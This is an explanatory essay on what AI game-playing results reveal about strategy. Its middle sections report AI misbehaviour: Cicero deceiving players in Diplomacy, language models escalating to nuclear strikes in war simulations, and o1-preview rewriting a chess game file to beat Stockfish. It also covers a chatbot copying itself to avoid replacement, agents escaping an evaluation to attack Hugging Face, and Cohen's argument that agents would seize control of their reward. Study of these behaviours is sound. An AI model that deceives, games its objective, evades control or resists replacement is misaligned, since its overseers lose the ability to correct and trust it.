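The futurist George Gilder makes a similar point about games in general, which Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* sums up as "the map is the territory". A stone on a Go board doesn't represent anything beyond itself, so it can't be inaccurate the way a pin on the general's map can. Much of the general's work is finding out where her map is wrong.

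### Whether better planning pays as well in the world

Even a system that understood the general's map might gain less from superhuman planning than a chess program does. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They accept that AI will surpass people at many technical tasks, but doubt that it will have a large advantage in strategies that take years and depend on many people.

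Barak and Edelman's main reason is that complex systems become unpredictable over long periods. An advanced weather model is much better than a simple rule for the next few days, but far enough ahead, both do little better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of business and politics. Beyond some time horizon, more intelligence hardly improves a forecast, so an elaborate plan that depends on the forecast has little advantage over a simple one.

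They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

One argument is that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

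Training is also harder when plans are long. If every step of a plan has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end, a ten-step plan avoids dead ends about 60% of the time, and a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time. A system rewarded only at the end would rarely get a useful signal. It also couldn't return to an earlier point in a war and try something else, as AlphaZero could in chess.

Barak and Edelman conclude that the relevant contest is between an AI that makes long-term plans and people who use AI tools for short-term work. They compare an AI chief executive, whose strategy people would have to trust blindly, with an AI adviser, whose suggestions people could check against measures such as revenue. They think such an adviser would plausibly help set strategy, but they see less evidence for this than for AI's usefulness in narrower decisions. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems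 with short-term goals, such as AI engineers.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence. Voters and boards choose leaders for many reasons besides ability, and the heads of large firms scored higher than the heads of small ones. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a far more capable system would gain. One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a big advantage. That is true, but the AI would still have to recognise the strategy before the world became unpredictable.

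A better reply is that a strategist doesn't need to forecast the distant future. She can keep her options open, watch what happens and change her plan. Small advantages in many short-term decisions add up. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests, it has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of them. With 1,000 contests, that rises to about 99.9%. This is true even if the outcome of the thousandth contest is almost as uncertain as a coin toss when the first one begins.

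Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term AI tools would have the same advantage in each decision. This answer holds if people can use the tools without slowing them down. The PLA writers who predicted a battlefield singularity thought people would slow them down in war. The delay would matter much less in a company that makes a few major decisions a year.

Parts of the essay are also dated. It uses GPT-3 as an example of a successful language model and says that reinforcement learning has achieved very little outside games and simple settings. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train language models in maths and programming. But a computer can quickly check the results of those tasks, so this progress doesn't refute the claim about long-term strategy.

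### A program that negotiates for territory

Unlike KataGo, a language model is trained on text about ports, armies and treaties, so a person doesn't have to represent them as stones on a board. Researchers at Meta combined such a model with a planning system to play Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

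*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) presents the program Cicero. Cicero uses the board and the conversations to predict what each player will do. It then chooses its own orders and the moves it will try to get its partners to make. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages that fit this plan, and filters remove those that make no sense or would reveal too much.

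Self-play alone doesn't work well here, because programs that learn only from one another can develop habits that human partners don't understand. Cicero's planning therefore balances the value of an order against how likely a person would be to give it. In simplified form, the probability of an order *a* is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where τ is the probability that a human player would choose it, *Q* is its expected value, and λ sets how closely Cicero stays to human play. In an invented example, people defend a centre 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. Defending is worth 0.4 and attacking 0.6. If λ is 1, the program attacks with a probability of 23%. If λ is 0.1, the probability is 65%.

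Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's play is closer to strategic understanding than anything a Go program does, since Cicero had to deal with people who could lie and change their minds. However, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people, mainly through good tactics, but had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

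Cicero sometimes misled people. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to attack England and then promised to support England. Meta had trained Cicero to write messages that matched its plans, but a system that plans how to capture supply centres can still make promises that help it capture them.

Cicero pursued supply centres because its designers wrote the scoring into its planning system. Its conquests are therefore poor evidence that language models tend to seek territory.

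### Language models as heads of state

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues gave language models much more freedom in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, including negotiating, trading, invading and launching nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a base model without safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular event.

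The researchers gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. In the scenario without a starting event, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Some models launched nuclear attacks, though rarely.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two at a time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

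The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. They also bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline. Describing it as peaceful or aggressive would therefore be incomplete without stating the conditions of the game.

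Neither study included people playing the same scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

### What a simulated conquest shows

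When a model invades a neighbour in one of these simulations, it may be playing the role researchers gave it, as leader of a country in crisis, just as an actor can play a conqueror without wanting land. The only consequences are also those in the rules. Nobody dies in a simulated nuclear strike, so a model that treats the exercise as fiction has little reason to act as if people did.

The model may instead be repeating a pattern from human writing. Histories and novels describe crises that led to war in more detail than those that ended quietly, so a model that continues a crisis in a typical way may escalate it. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Base once explained its actions by reproducing the opening text of *Star Wars*. Imitation accounts for this much better than a plan to gain territory does.

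A disposition would be more worrying, because the model would tend to take control of things in many situations, including ones without countries, enemies or instructions to compete. This is wanting in the behaviourist sense. It could have started as a pattern in writing, but the important difference is that it continues outside the story.

The existing simulations can't separate these explanations, because the role, the language of war and the chance to seize territory appear together. An experiment could vary them one at a time, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

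Each model would control several regions and could trade with its neighbours, leave them alone or take their land. Trading would be at least as profitable as taking land, so that a model wouldn't choose conquest just because the rules favoured it. In some runs, the model would play an expansionist ruler, and in others a ruler who wanted to keep the existing borders. Other runs would keep the same choices and payoffs but replace countries and armies with coloured tokens. Finally, the model would do an ordinary job, such as scheduling work on shared computers, where it could take capacity that it didn't need and that was reserved for another team.

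| Explanation | With a ruler content with the borders | With tokens instead of countries | In the scheduling job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned role | Seizing mostly stops | Seizing continues if the role still calls for it | Seizing stops |
| Pattern in human writing | Seizing continues if the story still resembles a war | Seizing becomes much rarer | Seizing stops |
| Disposition | Seizing continues | Seizing continues | The model takes capacity it doesn't need |

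More than one explanation could be true, so the size of each change would matter. Researchers could also train copies of a model on accounts of crises that ended peacefully. If those copies seized less land but took just as much computer capacity, the writing the model learned from would explain the conquests but not the scheduling.

The experiment would need many runs. Suppose a model seizes land in 60% of runs with countries and 40% with tokens. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point difference. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 7 points, and the same difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

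## Players that know about the world outside the game

In the war simulations, the language models could choose only from actions the researchers had listed. A language model that plays chess on a computer where it can run commands has many more options. It can predict what some of them would do, because its training text described computers, files, chess engines and human opponents.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can read about the computer it is using, so two models that choose the same legal moves could treat that computer very differently. A language model's aim is also less exact, because it usually comes from an instruction in words, such as "win this game", and the model has to work out what would count as winning. AlphaZero's search follows code that defines a win.

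Readers of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online dialogue about AI risk, discussed how an AI might beat a chess grandmaster. One pointed out that a person given this task would buy a copy of Stockfish rather than learn chess. Another imagined a system that only gives advice and looks for the plan most likely to work. It tells its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, rather than suggesting an opening. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, so he loses on purpose.

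A third reader replied that nobody needs to build a scheming system to win at chess, because much simpler ones can beat a grandmaster. Stockfish is one example. But companies build general models for other purposes, and anyone can then ask those models to play chess.

### What it takes to reach beyond the rules

A system can deliberately pursue a win by means outside the rules if it meets four conditions:

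1. It represents the machinery around the game, such as the computer that stores the position.
2. Its actions can affect that machinery.
3. Its objective is met by the recorded result, even if illegal play produced it.
4. It compares plans by how well they meet that objective.

A system that knows nothing about the machinery has no reason to interfere with it, even if its software has permission to. A system that knows about the machinery but can only move pieces has to keep playing. A system whose objective is to win by legal moves gains nothing by changing the record. A system that doesn't compare plans by their results may continue as a typical chess player would, even if it could do other things.

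These conditions are needed for deliberate pursuit, but a system can also affect things outside the game by accident. The tic-tac-toe player crashed its rivals with an enormous board because evolution had selected a habit that won games. It had no information about their memory and did not compare plans.

| System | Represents the machinery | Can affect it | Objective met by the recorded result | Compares plans by its objective |
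|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No | No, apart from side effects such as memory use | No, it scores only positions in the game | Yes, but only sequences of legal moves |
| AlphaZero | No | No, apart from the same side effects | No, its search scores only positions in the game | Yes, but only sequences of legal moves |
| Language model that can only name moves | In general, and in detail if the prompt describes it | Hardly at all | Depends on its instructions and training | Sometimes |
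| Language model with general computer access | Yes, and it can find out more | Yes | Depends on its instructions and training | Sometimes |

The two language models in the table could have the same parameters and differ only in the software that passes on their output. If that software accepts only a legal move, the model can do little more than choose moves that might unsettle a particular opponent. If the software also forwards comments to a human player, the model could try flattery or threats, as in the story about Madrid.

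Access to a computer does not determine whether a model meets two of the conditions, which are treating the recorded result as its objective and comparing plans by that objective. Both depend on what people tell the model and how they trained it. Researchers cannot tell from the model's design whether it meets either condition, so they have to observe what it does.

### Models that tampered with a chess game

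In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, gave seven language models the task of beating Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of them. Fortune (2025) reports that the models entered their moves through general access to a computer. Each model could also write out its reasoning before a move. Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model, and TIME reported these results:

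| Model | Tried to tamper without a hint | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% of trials | Never |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | Never | – |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Never, though they tried after a hint | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Never | – |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that the hint was that normal play would not succeed. It also names OpenAI's o3 among the models that tampered, although o3 isn't among the models in TIME's account.

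In one trial, o1-preview was losing. It reasoned that it had to beat Stockfish, but "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the record of the game, and Stockfish resigned.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the percentages are approximate, because developers change their models without telling users. o1-preview tampered more often in early tests, which Palisade left out of its results, than in later ones, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's restrictions. R1's measured success rate may be too low, because heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unreliable during the study.

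About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to tamper succeeded. It had almost no chance of beating Stockfish legally, so tampering would have been the better plan in every trial if only the recorded result mattered to it. Yet it played on without tampering in 63% of trials. In those, it may have missed the option, taken the task to mean winning by legal moves, or continued the game without comparing plans.

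The opponent matters too. A model that cares only about the recorded result has little to gain from a risky trick against a beginner it beats 95% of the time. The models in Palisade's study faced an opponent they couldn't beat. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out, the study shows what a model does when honesty conflicts with achieving its goal. It doesn't measure how often a model cheats in games it could win by playing chess.

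### Whether the prompt invited it

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that calling this behaviour cheating is "anthropomorphizing wildly". In his view, the models had a task and solved it with the moves available to them, which included rewriting the position. López reports this objection in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* and finds it more plausible that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal moves. López writes that tampering despite such an instruction would be an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system act on its makers' values.

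Bergstrom is right that the results don't show an intention to deceive or any awareness of doing wrong. A person who breaks the rules of chess usually knows that others expect her not to. No condition in the study established the same about a model.

His description still fits what one would expect from the four conditions. If a system treats every action the computer allows as a move in the game, its objective is the recorded result. Most people who ask a system to win at chess want it to play by the rules, and don't think to add that it shouldn't move the other player's pieces. For other tasks, the unstated expectations are much harder to list. TIME gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book a table at a full restaurant and uses a weakness in the booking system to displace other diners.

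The wording also can't explain the differences between the models. All seven had the task of beating Stockfish, and five didn't tamper unless they got a hint. The prompt didn't rule out tampering, but something about o1-preview and R1 made them more likely to do it.

### Why an agent might interfere with its own reward

Palisade could have closed the gap in its instruction by adding "using only legal moves". *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no such addition would work for some future agents, because they would learn their goals from ambiguous evidence.

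Their argument concerns reinforcement learning. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but two explanations fit every reward it has received:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent could compare these explanations by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the card, which would refute the explanation about the box. No test of this kind could refute the explanation about the camera, because the agent's reward is always the number the camera records.

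The agent's past rewards leave its goal as ambiguous as legal games leave the meaning of a win. Cohen and his colleagues add a reason to expect that a capable agent would go and look for more evidence. The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen lists in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unfamiliar environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
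2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the explanation about the camera.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as gaining secure control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, where winning is possible.

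In an invented example, the agent earns 0.8 a day on average by improving the world and would earn 1 a day by controlling the camera. It gives the explanation about the camera a probability *q*, plans *N* days ahead, and would lose *k* in reward by running the test. Leaving aside the cost of taking control afterwards, the test is worth running if

$$q \times (1 - 0.8) \times N > k$$

If *q* is 1% and *N* is 10,000, the left side is 20, so the agent should run any test that requires giving up less than 20. If it plans only five days ahead, the left side falls to 0.01. If it plans 10,000 days ahead but assigns the camera explanation a probability of one in a billion, the left side is 0.000002, and hardly any test would be worth running.

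An agent that has run the test and controls the camera still has a reason to do more, because somebody might switch it off or move the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the agent would keep using resources to make its reward slightly safer, for instance by reducing the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's summary describes an outcome in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food. The three researchers write in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

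### Why the argument spares chess programs

Cohen doesn't expect a chess program to behave this way. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "the world is a chessboard and winning earns reward" is a far simpler explanation than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. The agent would therefore be very strongly biased against the second explanation and wouldn't try to test it. Cohen adds that even if it did try, designing an experiment out of pawn moves would be hard.

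Another reason the argument doesn't apply to AlphaGo is that DeepMind gave it the rules of Go, whereas Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn how its environment works. Cohen thinks "optimal control", meaning choosing actions in an environment the system already knows, describes AlphaGo better than reinforcement learning does.

Neither protection applies to a general model. Nobody can write down the rules of an office or the internet and give them to it. It also needs a detailed understanding of computers and people to do its ordinary work, so an explanation of reward that mentions them adds little complexity. Cohen expects many advanced agents to start from pre-trained models of the world, much as developers now start from pre-trained language models.

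In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, says the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand the evaluation's scorer. An agent unsure where its reward comes from would have a reason to understand the scorer, but so would an agent that was only trying to do well on its assigned task.

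### Objections to the argument about reward

Some researchers deny that a trained agent would aim at reward. They think training might make it aim at something that went along with reward, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Cohen accepts that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying only to win, but he thinks agents that must handle new tasks are different. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent has to use its early attempts to find out what earns reward and its later ones to earn it. Cohen argues that an agent that had learned to pursue reward in these games would at least consider doing so elsewhere, and would find that it works.

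The example shows that such an agent must use reward as evidence, but it is less convincing about what the agent would then aim at. A person who learns a video game from its score usually goes on to play for points and doesn't open the console to change the score. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, which evolution supplied without any learning from reward, so human restraint is little evidence of how an agent that learns only from reward would behave. This answer works less well for language models, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins and so aren't pure reward learners either.

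Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the view of rationality behind such arguments. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she says that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources so that nobody can stop her. Cohen's interviewer raised a similar point about the effort that extreme precautions take. Cohen replied that people have a sense that using up energy is bad, and that it is unclear how to build this sense into an agent that only maximises reward. Even if he is right about such agents, it is unclear whether anyone will build them.

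Designers might also avoid one of the assumptions on purpose. Cohen and his colleagues discuss several ways of doing so:

- A myopic agent plans only a short way ahead, so a test is rarely worth its cost.
- A risk-averse agent avoids experiments that might turn out badly.
- An imitating agent does what a person would do, without searching for the plan that earns the most.
- A quantilizer picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one.

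They have concerns about each. Cohen suspects that a quantilizer might not be capable enough for some purposes, and he expects many companies to want agents that plan far ahead.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) are more hopeful in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They study when tampering with its reward would help an agent reach its other aims, which makes tampering an instrumental goal, and they describe designs that remove this goal. Hutter is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is more about particular designs than about the danger. Cohen objects that one of the solutions works only if the agent already knows its environment, as it can in chess but not in the world.

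Even with figures he calls optimistic, Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance that AI will eventually cause an existential catastrophe if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. The estimate combines his personal judgments about laws, companies and each assumption, so someone who disagrees with any of them will get a different number.

The chess study doesn't test his argument. The models weren't learning from rewards as they played, and they got no reward for tampering with the game, so something other than a present reward must explain why two of them did it.

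### A desire, an instruction or a habit

A model that tampers with a game might have a lasting desire to win, in the behaviourist sense, and would try to win even if nobody had asked it to play. It might instead be following an instruction, and would stop once the instruction no longer applied. Or its training might have given it a habit of looking for any way to succeed, in chess and in other tasks.

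Palisade's results are not evidence that models have a lasting desire to win, because every trial gave the model the task of winning. To test for such a desire, researchers would have to leave a game running on a computer, ask a model to do something unrelated, and see whether it interfered with the game.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, applied to language models. But the subgoal of survival needn't outlast the goal it serves. A model that resisted being switched off during a game might not resist once the game was over.

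In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He took this as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in a document by Anthropic. Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. If the magazine has identified the right test, that instruction explains the behaviour at least as well as a will to survive does.

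The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further in the same essay, arguing that a system could care about surviving only if it had to keep itself in existence, as living cells do and current language models don't. Even if he is right, a model could bring about its survival reliably enough to count as wanting it in the behaviourist sense.

A model that only follows instructions can also be dangerous. Mitchell doubts that today's models have desires, but she warns that a model with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

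Ladish favours training as the explanation. OpenAI and DeepSeek had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1-preview and R1 to solve problems by trial and error, and he told TIME that rewarding models for solving difficult challenges trains them "to be relentless". A model trained on tasks where only the final score counts may carry that relentlessness over to chess, just as an agent in a maze can keep preferring a colour that is no longer rewarded.

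*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation with newer models. It found that reasoning models from all the frontier AI companies engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased it, and models did it more often when they reasoned for longer. Standard countermeasures applied when the models were run didn't fully eliminate it.

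The researchers couldn't determine what the models had learned. Training may have rewarded particular exploits that the models then generalised, or it may have taught a style of reasoning that considers more options and therefore finds more loopholes. Companies don't publish the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't check. Models trained this way don't always develop the habit. For most of the tasks in the study, at least one model rarely used an exploit, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini never tampered with Palisade's chess games. TIME reports it is unclear whether OpenAI had blocked this one trick or had made its models less deceptive in general.

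An instruction and a habit can also work together. The instruction gives the model a result to achieve, and the habit affects which methods it considers. Adding "use only legal moves" should stop a model that was only following the instruction as it understood it. If the model tampers anyway, the habit is strong enough to override part of the instruction. If it also tampers with games that nobody asked it to win, it wants to win in the behaviourist sense, even if the desire began as a habit.

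## What a game result tells an assessor

People assessing what an AI system can do and whether it is safe to use often have a game result to consider. The result is easy to understand, and the winner is clear. How much it shows about anything besides the game depends on how the system became good at the game.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, distinguishes a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it acquires new skills, and uses the word "intelligence" only for that efficiency. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

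In people, skill is good evidence of this efficiency. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that would also help them learn other things. Developers can give a program the same skill without those abilities. In Chollet's terms, they can "buy" it by building in their own knowledge of the game or by supplying unlimited practice.

Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and takes the action stored for it. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better than before at handling anything unlike them.

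OpenAI Five practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it played a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against the system, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Researchers once expected to learn more about human thought from building chess programs. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning and learning from books. People do use these abilities to play chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without most of them. According to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

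### Narrow and general performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose a grid for classifying AI systems, known as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) One side of the grid is performance compared with people. The other is generality, which is either narrow, for a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Three of its levels are enough to show where game programs belong:

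| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

AlphaZero is rated four levels above the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but it is not in the general column with ChatGPT. Getting better at chess would not move it there, because a general rating depends on the level a system reaches across most tasks.

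Some researchers think two categories, narrow and general, are too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their five levels, which depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even people should not be called general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. The paper instead recommends measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn, which is close to Chollet's proposal.

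Placing a real model in the general column is also hard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, acknowledges that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack reliable comparisons with people.

### How much a win should change an estimate

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a game result should change her estimate. Let *S* mean that a system is good at real-world strategy, and let *E* be the result. In terms of odds, the rule is

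$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The numbers here are illustrative. Before seeing a result, the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is good at real-world strategy, so the odds are 1 to 9.

She then learns that it plays superhuman Go after specialised training. Suppose such training succeeds 90% of the time whether or not the system is good at real-world strategy. The last fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds don't change and her estimate stays at 10%.

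Suppose she learns instead that the system did well at games it had never seen. The probability of this is 60% if the system is good at real-world strategy and 10% if it isn't. The fraction is now 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and her estimate rises to 40%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not on how impressive the result is. The same result can also be stronger evidence if the system reached it another way. If a language model read the rules of Go, played 50 practice games and then beat a professional, its win would be much harder to explain without some general ability to learn.

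### Games the player has never seen

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests designed to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the newest version, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing the last move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim.

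The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

A player's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions they need compared with a person who is new to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the ratio is squared, so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. People solved every game, but at launch players were compared with the second-best of ten people, so most people would score below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games.

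Scores on games that the foundation doesn't publish rose very quickly in 2026:

| When | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised version of the foundation's paper. The Decoder originally reported a best score of 0.37%. Opus 5's score is in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both of Astra's scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

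ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence about how quickly a model learns than about how it would deal with a rival. At least one of the games has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules. No opponent studies the player's habits, bluffs or changes its aims. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader doubt that tests of this kind may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

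### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of a game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

Astra's best score with the Standard harness and its best score with the adapter also come from different settings for how much it reasons. At "max" it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, and at "high" it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter with reasoning set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

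OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the published games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

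The two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. Someone who wants to misuse a model won't choose a harness that limits its memory, so an assessor who is worried about what the model could do should look at the best set-up a user could easily put together.

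Some harnesses do more than restore a model's memory. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill in the familiar game evidently came from the people who built the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet would exclude harnesses made for the test but allow general settings available to all of a company's customers. Astra's 99.9% counts under that rule. A score of 100% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is harder to interpret, because developers report those results themselves and can study the published games while building their systems.

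Comparisons between models are easy to get wrong for the same reason. Many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With similar minimal harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for Sol also doesn't show that Sol outperforms Opus 5, which scored 30.16%, because Sol was playing the published games, and it scored higher on those even with the official harness.

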